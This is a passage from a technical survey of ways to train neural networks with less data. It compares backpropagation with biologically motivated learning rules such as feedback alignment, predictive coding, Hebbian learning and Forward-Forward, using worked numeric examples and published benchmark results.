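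A 1.6-fold reduction is real but ordinary progress. Other parts of the training process may offer inexpensive gains of this size, and several could be combined if they don't overlap. Nothing in this experiment suggests that better patterns would increase the saving to a factor of a thousand.

### When a data saving is worth paying for

Ordinary web text costs very little per token, so a laboratory that still has plenty of it should usually train on more text instead of using a method like q0. The choice changes when data are expensive. Suppose, with invented prices, that a company needs 100,000 hours of recordings of people operating a robot, at $50 an hour, and $100,000 of computation, for a total of $5.1 million. If the ratios from the Slowrun experiments applied to robots, which nobody has tested, the options would be as follows.

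| Data multiplier | Cost of recordings | Cost of computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $0.1 million | $5.1 million |
| 4 | $1.25 million | $0.1 to $0.23 million | about $1.4 million |
| 10 | $0.5 million | about $4 million | about $4.5 million |
| 12.9 | $0.4 million | about $23 million | about $23 million |

The company should take the cheap fourfold saving in recordings but not the more expensive savings. If each recording cost a hundred times as much, the tenfold saving would be the best choice. Robots can practise inside a learned simulator, which also replaces recordings with computation.

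Biologists may be unable to get more data, however much they can pay. A disease that affects 300 people can't provide 3,000 patients, and an experiment that follows animals for two years can't produce its results sooner. A researcher might therefore be glad to use 200 times as much computation to learn as much from 300 patients as an ordinary method would from 3,000. It is unknown whether these methods would achieve that, because the experiments used text rather than medical records, and even the smallest used millions of tokens.

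Language models may end up in a similar position. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year. After five years at those rates, a laboratory would have about 1,000 times as much computation. It would need about 32 times as much text under the Chinchilla rule, but the supply would have grown by only 16%. A data multiplier of about 28 would make up the difference, and the laboratory would have plenty of computation to use for achieving it.

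It is unclear whether the existing methods will still work at that scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated and reworded text. They extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or reworded tokens and η is how useful each one is compared with a fresh token (1 means equally useful, 0 means useless). They found that η falls as repetitions accumulate, so the total benefit levels off, and that this happens sooner for larger models and for models with more text per parameter.

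Their fitted coefficients suggest that the benefit of repeating data could fall steeply as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition is worth as much as adding fresh text equal to about 14 times the original dataset for a model with 30 million parameters, and about 4 times for one with 600 million. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it would be worth only about 0.6 times the original dataset. This last figure could be far off, because it extrapolates to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained.

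Kim and colleagues are more optimistic. They repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from the resulting curves that the fivefold saving will persist with more. This doesn't directly contradict Qin's result, because Kim's team also increased the size and number of the networks, while Qin's team measured the benefit of repetition and rewording for a network of a given size. But 1.6 billion tokens is about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 was trained on. Before a laboratory could rely on a large data multiplier for a frontier model, someone would have to test one on at least hundreds of billions of distinct tokens.

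## Can a network learn from approximate error signals as well as from backpropagation?

The ensembles, generated text and cellular automata changed what a network trained on and how often, but backpropagation still computed every gradient. A brain probably can't run textbook backpropagation, so it must assign credit some other way, which might partly explain why it needs so little data. Most of the substitutes researchers have tested still send errors back through the network, but the errors are approximate.

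### What a brain would need for backpropagation

In the small network with two hidden units, backpropagation multiplied the output error by the weights leading to the output, 3 and −1. A computer keeps the weights in memory and can use them in either direction. In a brain, a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and spikes cross it in only one direction. The error would have to return through other synapses, which would also need strengths of 3 and −1. Whenever learning changed the forward synapses, the backward ones would have to change to match.

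Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Signals can travel back along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly to carry errors in this way (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016, *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*).

Backpropagation also needs two separate phases. The network first computes its output, then sends back errors that must not disturb the activity they are meant to correct. But in the brain, feedback connections influence the activity of the neurons they reach. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports separate phases in the brain, and noted that most proposed alternatives to backpropagation need them too.

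The phases also delay learning in the early layers. In a 50-layer network, the first layer's weights can't change until the signal has passed through the other 49 layers and the error has come back through them. The network has to store the first layer's activity until then, but an animal's eyes and ears keep delivering new input in the meantime.

### Fixed random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones for a network to learn. Let e be the error at the output and W the weights from the hidden layer to the output. Backpropagation gives the hidden layer the error signal Wᵀe, where Wᵀ is the same set of weights used in the reverse direction. Their method, feedback alignment, changes only this signal, replacing it with Be, where B is a set of fixed random weights.

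Suppose both feedback weights in the small network are 0.5. The output error is −1, so both hidden units receive a signal of −0.5, whereas with backpropagation they received −3 and +1. The second signal now has the wrong sign. The network can still learn as long as the signal points, on average, within 90 degrees of the correct one, and this one does, because 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 is positive. After one update, the output rises from 1 to 1.09, compared with 1.45 with backpropagation.

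The signals improve with training because the forward weights come to resemble the feedback weights. When the output is too low, feedback alignment makes hidden units with positive feedback weights more active and those with negative ones less active. The output weights learn as they do in backpropagation, so the same error increases each one in proportion to its hidden unit's activity. The units made more active by the feedback therefore gain the most output weight. Over many examples, the output weights take on roughly the pattern of the feedback weights, and B begins to work like Wᵀ.

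On handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached an error of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. It still reached 2.4% when Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections. Another version, which used noisy spiking units and ran the forward and backward pathways at the same time, reached 1.8%.

Recognising digits is an easy task, though. Bartunov and colleagues tried feedback alignment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Feedback alignment was wrong on 93.1% of the test images and backpropagation on 71.4%. Both error rates are high because the researchers did not use convolutional networks, which share weights across the image. They considered this unrealistic for a brain, since many distant synapses would have to stay identical. They had also chosen the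 network designs to suit a different method, and they warned that more tuning might help. Even so, the gap was large, and it was larger still in later tests with better networks.

In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) sent the output error directly to every hidden layer through separate random weights, so no layer had to wait for the error to pass through the layers above it. In fully connected networks, this worked almost as well as backpropagation on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Bartunov and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet because the random connections from the output to every hidden unit did not fit in their graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory.

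Target propagation tells each layer what its activity should have been, instead of how wrong it was. Each layer learns a function g that approximately reverses the step to the next layer, so that g turns the next layer's activity back into its own. If h is a layer's activity, h′ the next layer's activity and t′ the next layer's target, the layer's own target is

t = h + g(t′) − g(h′).

The subtraction cancels much of the error in g, because g is usually wrong in similar ways for t′ and h′. The layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to t, so it never needs the forward weights of later layers. On ImageNet, the best version was wrong 98.3% of the time, even though it used a gradient to set the target for the next-to-last layer. A version without that gradient was wrong 99.3% of the time. Bartunov and colleagues suspect that a category label contains too little information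 to reverse. The label "dog" doesn't determine how hundreds of units should have responded to a particular photograph.

Even where these methods work, they don't reduce the computation needed for training. Multiplying errors by B takes as many operations as multiplying them by Wᵀ, so feedback alignment still uses about 6 FLOP per weight per example. Target propagation uses more, because it also has to train the reverse functions.

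### Learning the feedback weights

Feedback alignment works much better if the backward weights are trained too. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to train them without transmitting any synapse's strength to another synapse.

The first, the weight mirror, alternates between ordinary learning and a mode in which the neurons of one layer fire at random. If x is the random activity and y = Wx is the activity it causes in the next layer, each backward weight changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends:

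ΔB = η x yᵀ,

where η is a small step size. A neuron with a strong forward connection to another will often be active together with it, so the backward weight between them grows strong too. Averaged over the noise, B moves towards a multiple of Wᵀ. A little weight decay removes whatever random values B started with. Akrout and colleagues suggest that a brain could do this during sleep or before birth, since it needs no input from the senses.

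The second method adapts an algorithm that Kolen and Pollack published in 1994. If a forward and a backward synapse change by the same amount at each step, and both also decay by a fraction λ, each step multiplies the difference between their strengths by 1 − λ. With a decay of 1%, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps. Each synapse can compute its own change from the activity and error signals that reach it, so the synapses don't have to send their changes to each other.

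Akrout and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. They also tested sign-symmetry, in which the backward weights copy only whether each forward weight is positive or negative.

| Backward weights | Error, ResNet-18 | Error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (backpropagation) | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Learned by weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
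| Learned by Kolen-Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Correct signs only, best setting | 37.8% | 32.6% |
| Fixed and random | 97.4% | 98.9% |

With fixed random feedback weights, the angle between the error signals and the correct ones stayed above 80 degrees in most layers. At 80 degrees, only about a sixth of each signal points in the right direction. The weight mirror kept the angle below 25 degrees, and Kolen-Pollack brought it close to zero. Correct signs alone removed most of the gap with backpropagation, so approximate feedback can train a deep network if it is accurate enough.

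The Kolen-Pollack method requires the two synapses to make exactly matching changes. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) calls this as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry, although networks still learned well with some noise in the changes. The best settings depended strongly on the network's design. Both methods also end with backward weights that mirror the forward ones, while connections between cortical neurons are often one-way and far from perfectly matched.

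Ji-An and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, avoided mirrored synapses by adding a group of neurons to the backward path. Errors pass through fixed random weights B into the extra group, then through learned weights R into the layer below. The rule for R is

ΔR = η x (Be)ᵀ,

where x is the activity of the layer below and e is the error in the layer above. With weight decay, the product RB comes to match Wᵀ, though neither R nor B does so alone. They called this product feedback alignment. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it classified 68.5% of images correctly, against 69.7% for backpropagation. A variant reached 69.3% by choosing B so that its columns are at right angles to one another. Ji-An and Benna acknowledge that it is unclear how a brain could learn such a precise arrangement.

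The extra neurons also add computation. In Ji-An and Benna's experiment on handwritten digits, the added group was ten times the size of the layer sending the error. Between two layers of equal width, a group that size raises the computation from 6 to about 64 FLOP per forward weight for each example, nearly eleven times as much.

All these methods succeed by getting closer to the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly. Their success removes one of the main reasons for thinking that brains can't do something similar. But a network that receives nearly the same gradients should need about as many examples as one trained with backpropagation. The data multiplier k therefore stays near 1 while the computation per sample, m, is 1 or more, so training doesn't take less computation on an ordinary computer.

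### Two results from autumn 2026

Spiking neurons offer another way to learn the feedback. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so comparing moments when it only just fired with moments when it almost did shows how its spikes affect other neurons. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) used this effect to train the backward weights, which worked better than fixed random feedback on several sets of small images.

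Spike-based alignment learning, which Timo Gierlich, Mihai Petrovici and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the timing of spikes instead. If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one from B to A, A will make B fire more often than B makes A fire. Small random variations in timing reveal this imbalance at each synapse, which can then correct it. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) reports that the method matched up the connections in every network the team tested and recognised images much better than models that can't correct such imbalances. Backpropagation was still the most accurate. Petrovici says the goal is to understand learning in brains and to design chips that move less information over long distances, not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers.

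A group at MIT asked where the feedback circuit would come from in the first place. Most models of learning in the brain assume that each forward neuron already has a partner in the feedback pathway. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, published in its final form in October 2026, started with random connections everywhere. Their design has one stream of neurons that carries the input upward, another that carries errors downward, and connections in both directions between the streams. All four sets of connections change by the same kind of rule:

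change = step size × (teaching signal at the receiving neuron) × (activity of the sending neuron) − decay.

A changing connection always gets its teaching signal from other connections. A forward connection, for example, gets it from the error stream.

Liao and colleagues proved that a forward weight's update then approaches the ordinary gradient step multiplied by a matrix. The network learns this matrix during training, and the matrix can't turn the step against the gradient. One condition is that the error stream has at least as many neurons as the forward stream in each layer. Another is that the route down through the error stream stays closely matched to the reverse of the forward route. This match improved in most layers during successful runs, but they did not prove that it always does. In an example with four hidden layers, the match broke down near the input and training became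 unstable.

The self-assembled networks were more accurate than networks trained with backpropagation on six of seven image datasets, and 0.05 percentage points less accurate on the seventh. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where they classified 51.9% of images correctly, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation. These were small, fully connected networks, and ordinary convolutional networks get over 90% on CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would still do better than backpropagation in a strong network. When only the forward weights could learn, accuracy was about 40%, no better than that of a network without hidden layers. The network matched backpropagation only when all four sets of weights could learn.

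Accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked when the feedback pathway had eight times as many parameters as the forward one. Just using and updating those weights would take about six times as much computation as backpropagation. Liao says in Michalowski (2026), *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, that the work is about biology: "The brain has to organize itself." A commentary, *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2026), lists stability in deeper networks among the unsolved problems.

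### Letting activity settle before weights change

In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the error changes the neurons' activity first and the weights afterwards. Both methods define an energy, a single number that depends on the activity and the weights. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems like these, in which the activity changes quickly to reduce the energy and then settles, while the weights change slowly.

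Predictive coding began as a theory of perception, in which higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones. When researchers use it to train a classifier, the predictions often run the other way, from input to output. The energy, in its simplest form, is half the sum of the squared differences between each neuron's activity and its predicted activity.

A chain with one hidden unit is enough to show the steps. Let the input be 1, the first weight w = 1 and the second weight v = 2. An ordinary forward pass gives a hidden activity h of 1 and an output of 2. If the correct output is 7, the network holds the output at 7 and has the energy

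E = ½(h − w × 1)² + ½(7 − v × h)².

The hidden unit now has two conflicting influences. The input predicts that it should be 1, while the correct output would require 3.5. At each settling step, h moves by a small fraction of

−(h − 1) + 2 × (7 − 2h).

With a fraction of 0.1, h goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and eventually settles at 3. The remaining errors are 2 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at the unit it leads to times the activity of the unit it comes from, both of which are available at the synapse. This gives 2 × 1 = 2 for w and 1 × 3 = 3 for v. Backpropagation would have changed w in proportion to 10 and v in proportion to 5.

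The two updates nearly agree if the hidden activity barely moves. Multiplying the output term of the energy by 0.001 lets h rise only to 1.01, and dividing the resulting updates by 0.001 gives 9.96 and 5.03. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural networks and their training methods, reports two general results of this kind. Whittington and Bogacz proved that predictive coding gives the same gradients as backpropagation in the limit as the output error's influence on the activity approaches zero. Millidge and colleagues extended this to other kinds of networks by holding all the predictions at their original values while the errors settle. Holding them fixed in the example would give exactly 10 and 5, but it is hard to see why a brain would do this.

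Reaching this agreement takes a lot of extra computation. Each settling step computes the predictions and passes the errors back, which takes about 4 FLOP per weight, and the final update takes another 2. Backpropagation takes about 6 in total. At 150 steps, settling therefore takes about 100 times as much computation, which is the overhead Al Mubasher and Awad give for the study by Millidge and colleagues. With this extra computation, the networks in that study matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

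Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, lets the network settle twice. In the free phase it settles with only the input present, minimising an energy E. In the nudged phase it minimises E + β × loss, where β is a small number, so the output moves slightly towards the correct answer. If s is a neuron's activity, the weight between neurons i and j then changes in proportion to

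(sᵢsⱼ in the nudged phase − sᵢsⱼ in the free phase) / β.

As β approaches zero, this update approaches the gradient. For example, the exact update is 1 for a single connection with weight w = 1, input x = 1 and a target of 2. If the energy is ½s² − wxs, where s is the output, and β = 0.1, the output settles at 1 in the free phase and 1.091 in the nudged phase, and the rule gives 0.91. Nudging once towards the target and once away from it, then dividing the difference by 2β, gives 1.01. This version helped Laborieux and colleagues reach an error of 11.7% on CIFAR-10, within about 0.6 percentage points of a network trained with backpropagation.

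The weight transport problem partly remains here. Montanari and colleagues show that if every connection is equally strong in both directions, a standard network of this type has an energy that always falls. Without that symmetry, it may have no such energy. A resistor meets this condition because it conducts equally in both directions, but a pair of neurons would need two synapses of matching strength.

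### The largest networks trained so far

Al Mubasher and Awad collected the strongest published result for each family of methods. The table combines their figures with figures from the original experiments. It includes two rules that rely less on a backward pass. In dendritic localized learning, neurons use signals in their own branches, while Forward-Forward uses two forward passes.

| Method | Largest test | Correct | Backpropagation |
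|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, no shared weights | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Target propagation | ImageNet, no shared weights | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| Weight mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.5 to 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10; later, ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 88.3% on CIFAR-10 | about 88.9% |
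| Predictive coding | Tiny-ImageNet, about 15 layers | close to backpropagation | |
| Dendritic localized learning | CIFAR-100 and small parts of ImageNet | competitive | |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% with ResNet-50 |

The methods that do best on full-size ImageNet all send an error signal backward through weights trained to approximate the forward weights. The survey lists no published results on full-size ImageNet for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, and none of the families in the table has a published result for a large language model. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 16,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, which has about 26 million.

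Part of the gap may be due to hardware and effort. Engineers have spent decades tuning network designs and chips for backpropagation, and few groups have the money to train a large model with a method that might fail. But the difficulties with depth appear in small networks too, so scale alone doesn't explain them. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would revise their view if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or a GPT-class language model with comparable training compute.

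### Could settling reduce the data a network needs?

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argued that a settling network learns better when it doesn't approximate backpropagation. So far, such a network has looked like a computationally demanding way to approximate backpropagation. Under their principle, called prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time.

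Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, though it can still smell the fish. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose seeing the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation corrects the missing sound partly by weakening the connection from the sight of the river to the hidden unit. That also weakens the prediction of the smell, which was correct.

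If the network settles first, the hidden unit's activity falls from 1 to 2/3. The smell is now stronger than this activity predicts, so the same update also strengthens the connection from the hidden unit to the smell. When one update reduces the expected sound from 1 to 0.25, the expected smell falls to 0.50 with backpropagation but only to 0.74 with settling, so settling leaves the bear less to relearn the next time it visits the river.

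Song and colleagues compared the two approaches in small networks, mainly on pictures of clothing in ten categories, and on simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Networks that settled first learned better when they saw one example at a time, had only a few examples, learned several tasks in turn or had to adapt to a changing task. They also reproduced some patterns in how people and rats learn. This is the most direct evidence that a different way of assigning credit could improve sample efficiency, and the mechanism is plausible. But the tasks were tiny compared with language modelling, and developers of large models average their updates over thousands of examples or more, which may already cancel some of the interference that settling prevents.

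If settling takes 100 times as much computation per example, it reduces the total computation only when the network needs less than a hundredth of the examples. Using fewer steps would help: four steps take about three times as much computation as backpropagation, and in the chain with one hidden unit they cover 94% of the distance to the resting point. In a deep network, however, an error usually takes at least one step to cross each layer, so a 50-layer network would need dozens of steps before the layers near the input received any error.

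### Error signals in living cortex

Neuroscientists could learn little about the brain from the methods in this section if cortical neurons received only a general signal that things had gone well or badly. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether individual neurons receive their own teaching signals. This is hard to test in ordinary tasks because nobody knows how a given neuron should change to improve an animal's behaviour.

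The researchers got around this by connecting a mouse's cortex to a computer and choosing which neurons would control the reward. They picked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each, with opposite effects on the outcome, and then looked for signals in the neurons' dendrites. If the brain broadcast only a general signal, both groups should have received the same one.

In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Francioni and colleagues reported that dendrites in mice carried signals related to reward and error, and that the sign of these signals depended on whether a neuron helped or hindered the task. The signals also predicted how the neurons' activity would change during learning. When the researchers used light and genetically modified cells to disturb the signals, the mice learned less well, so the signals probably contribute to learning instead of merely accompanying it.

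This is strong evidence that the cortex can send different teaching signals to neighbouring neurons. It doesn't show which learning rule the cortex uses, since feedback alignment, target propagation and some forms of reinforcement learning would all produce such signals. The chosen neurons also controlled the outcome directly, like the last layer of a network, so the experiment doesn't show how the brain assigns credit to neurons many steps away from the result.

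If the cortex turns out to use something close to a gradient, the brain's sample efficiency would be less likely to come from how it assigns credit. Its prior, how it chooses its experiences and how much computation it does on each one would be more promising explanations.

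## Can a network learn with no error signal sent backward?

Feedback alignment, target propagation and predictive coding all carry some form of error from later layers to earlier ones. A simpler network could learn without this signal by changing each synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, a score computed within its own layer, or a single number broadcast to the whole network. If such a rule worked as well as backpropagation, a brain would need no backward pathway for errors, and its efficiency might come from something much simpler than a gradient.

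### Neurons that fire together

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both its ends are active together. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, write the rule as

Δw = η × x × y,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is a small step size.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines this by accounting for which neuron fires first. If the receiving neuron fires a time t after the sending one, the synapse strengthens by A₊e^(−t/τ₊). If the receiving neuron fires first, by a time t, the synapse weakens by A₋e^(−t/τ₋). A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly it shrinks as the gap between spikes grows. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.006, and a gap of 40 milliseconds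 by only 0.001. The rule therefore strengthens synapses whose input could have helped cause the spike.

Neither formula depends on whether the network's output was right. In the small network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the input was 2, the hidden units were 1 and 2, and the output was 1. If the correct output is 2, w1 should rise and w2 should fall, and if it is 0, they should do the opposite. In both cases, Hebb's rule changes w1 in proportion to 2 × 1 = 2 and w2 in proportion to 2 × 2 = 4, so both weights move in the same direction, which is wrong for one of them.

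Broadcasting a reward doesn't solve this by itself. A reward can reverse both changes at once, but the two weights need opposite changes.

A layer can learn from correlations which patterns are common in its input. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, note that one version of Hebb's rule converges to the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. In a set of photographs, one such direction might be overall brightness, which is useful for summarising the pictures but not for telling cats from dogs. A deeper layer then learns which combinations of those features are common, whether or not they help the network produce the right output.

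Lv and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many learning rules. Hebb's rule reached 29.9% accuracy, even though gradients trained the last layer. A rule that combines spike timing with a reward reached 33.2%, and backpropagation reached 75.1%.

Hebbian learning becomes far more useful when the neurons in a layer compete, as they do in SoftHebb, which pushes them to respond to different patterns. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) lists SoftHebb's accuracy as 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet. ResNet-18 trained with backpropagation reaches about 70% on ImageNet. Competition gives the early layers no information about what a difficult task requires.

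### Real data against false data

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) replaces the usual forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. For handwritten digits, the program writes a label into each image, so a real example is a picture of a 7 marked "7" and a false one is the same picture marked "4".

Each layer computes a goodness score, usually the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make it high for real data and low for false data. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the layer's estimate of the probability that an example is real as

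p = σ(Σy² − θ).

Here y is the activity of each neuron, θ is a threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 4 and the real example produces activities of 1, 2 and 0 in a layer of three neurons. The layer's goodness is then 5 and p is 73%. If the false example produces activities of 1, 1 and 1, the goodness is 3 and p is 27%. Training raises p for the real example and lowers it for the false one.

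The resulting update is close to Hebb's rule. Increasing a weight raises the goodness in proportion to x × y, so training changes each active connection in that proportion, strengthening it on real data and weakening it on false data. The changes shrink as the layer becomes more certain. Between layers, the network rescales the activities to a standard size so that the next layer can't reuse the previous layer's goodness. To classify a new image, the program tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

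The original algorithm's two forward passes and two sets of weight changes take about 8 FLOP per weight per example, compared with 6 for backpropagation, so it doesn't save computation even when it needs no more examples than backpropagation.

The algorithm classifies handwritten digits with published accuracies from about 92% to 98.7%, depending on the implementation. Depth is a problem, however. Gong and colleagues found that in an eight-layer convolutional network, the later layers classified images less accurately than the earlier ones. When Lv and colleagues tried the algorithm on their convolutional network, it did no better than guessing.

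Gong and colleagues trained a network without the false data. Their method divides the output of each pattern detector into patches, measures the goodness of each patch, and uses fixed random weights to convert these measurements into a score for every category. Each layer then changes its own weights to raise the score of the correct category. The table compares this method with backpropagation in the same eight-layer network.

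| Task | Gong and colleagues' method | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 23.0% | 46.2% |

The gap is negligible on digits, but on ImageNet the method gets half as many images right as backpropagation does. An 11-layer version reached 26.2%, and a ResNet-18 four times as wide as usual reached 51.6%. The wide ResNet-18 is a large improvement, but it has about 16 times as many weights as the ordinary ResNet-18, which reaches 70% with backpropagation. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) lists another variant that reached 25.7% on ImageNet from scratch and 66.0% with transfer learning, which starts from features a network has already learned.

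### Giving every layer its own task

Without false data, Forward-Forward becomes a form of layer-local loss, in which each layer learns to predict the label on its own and no error passes between layers. The simplest form attaches a small classifier to each layer. This avoids the hardest part of credit assignment because each layer receives the correct label directly. In the comparison by Lv and colleagues, local losses scored 72.2% on CIFAR-10, only three points below backpropagation.

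The drawback is that each layer learns what helps it classify images immediately, not what would help later layers. For example, an early layer trained to tell dogs from cats may respond to fur colour because it helps straight away, and lose the short edges that a later layer could have combined into the outline of an ear. Harder tasks depend more on such intermediate features.

Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) report in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* that earlier Forward-Forward methods trailed backpropagation by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 28 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories at full image size. They argue that the ordinary goodness score measures how strongly each detector responds but not which detectors respond together. For example, two kinds of animal might produce the same total amount of "stripes" and "fur",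 but only one might have both in the same place. They added such combinations to the score and improved how the layers connect, which brought a 16-layer network to 73.0% accuracy.

They then let errors travel backward within blocks of four layers, but not between blocks. Accuracy rose to 84.0%, 3.6 points below full backpropagation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs in 200 categories, the method matched full backpropagation. Short-range error signals recover most of what purely local learning loses. This would be easier for a brain than sending errors through its whole depth, though the method still needs a backward pathway within each block.

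Jiang and colleagues cite two methods with local blocks, InfoPro and AugLocal, that have also worked on the full ImageNet. Both still use backpropagation inside their blocks and attach classifiers with several layers.

Strictly local learning could reduce the computation needed for each example. Backpropagation uses 6 FLOP per weight, 2 of them to pass errors to the layer below, so skipping that step saves up to a third of the computation, before counting the added classifiers. But Gong and colleagues say their method generally takes longer to train than backpropagation, which could easily cancel the saving.

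### Errors in dendrites

Lv and colleagues' dendritic localized learning is less local than it looks. It models each neuron on the pyramidal cells that make up most of the cortex, and divides it into three parts. One group of dendrites receives input from the layer below, which determines the neuron's activity u. Another group receives an expected activity x from the layer above. The cell body computes the error x − u, and the neuron's incoming weights change to reduce it.

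However, the method calculates the expected activity by sending the next layer's error through a separate set of backward weights, which learn at the same time as the forward weights. It therefore has more in common with feedback alignment than with Hebb's rule. With random, fixed backward weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only one point, but a network that predicted text failed to learn.

| Task | Dendritic localized learning | Backpropagation |
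|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Next character in the Harry Potter books | 33.7% | 51.9% |

Tiny-ImageNet is the largest image task the method has handled. Both it and backpropagation score poorly there because the researchers left out standard improvements to the network. The gap between the two is largest on text, the result that matters more for language models. The method took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as backpropagation for each pass over the training images. The researchers say they were aiming for biological realism, not speed.

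### Searching for a rule automatically

Researchers designed all these rules by hand, whereas Perin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for rules. It begins with a list of simple expressions made from quantities near a layer, such as the squared size of its output or the product of its output and its weighted input. A local loss is a weighted sum of these expressions. The program trains hundreds of copies of a small network for up to 500 steps, with each layer following the gradient of its own local loss, and then measures how well the copies perform the task. It then backpropagates through the entire training run to adjust each expression's weight in the sum, and repeats with new random networks.

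The result is a human-readable formula. For the first layer, the program found terms that reward strong responses, terms that stop the weights from growing too large, and terms that depend on the second layer's activity. The researchers suggest that the last group may partly replace the backward signal.

The rule was tested on a deliberately small problem, classifying five handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels, using a network with fewer than 800 weights. The discovered rule reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for training only the last two layers with backpropagation. The rule taught the first layer something useful, but setting that layer to the principal components, which a Hebbian rule can learn, gave 68%.

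The search took about two million short training runs, all using backpropagation. That much computation would be worthwhile if the formula could train much larger networks, but nobody has shown that it can.

### Random changes and one score

A network can also learn by trial and error. In weight perturbation, it makes small random changes to its weights, checks whether the loss went up or down, and keeps the changes that helped. This needs no backward pathway because the only feedback is a single number that every connection can receive.

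The difficulty is that all the weights change at once. Suppose each weight i moves up or down by a tiny amount ε, with a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1. If gᵢ is its true gradient, the loss changes by about

ΔL = ε(s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ).

To estimate the gradient of weight i, divide ΔL by ε and multiply by sᵢ. Since sᵢ × sᵢ = 1, the estimate is

gᵢ + the sum of sᵢsⱼgⱼ over all the other weights j.

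The second part is noise that averages to zero over many trials, because each of its terms is as likely to be positive as negative. In one trial, its variance is the sum of the squares of all the other gradients. Adding up the variances for all n weights gives n − 1 times the sum of the squared gradients. Averaging N trials divides this by N, so the ratio of squared noise to squared signal is (n − 1)/N.

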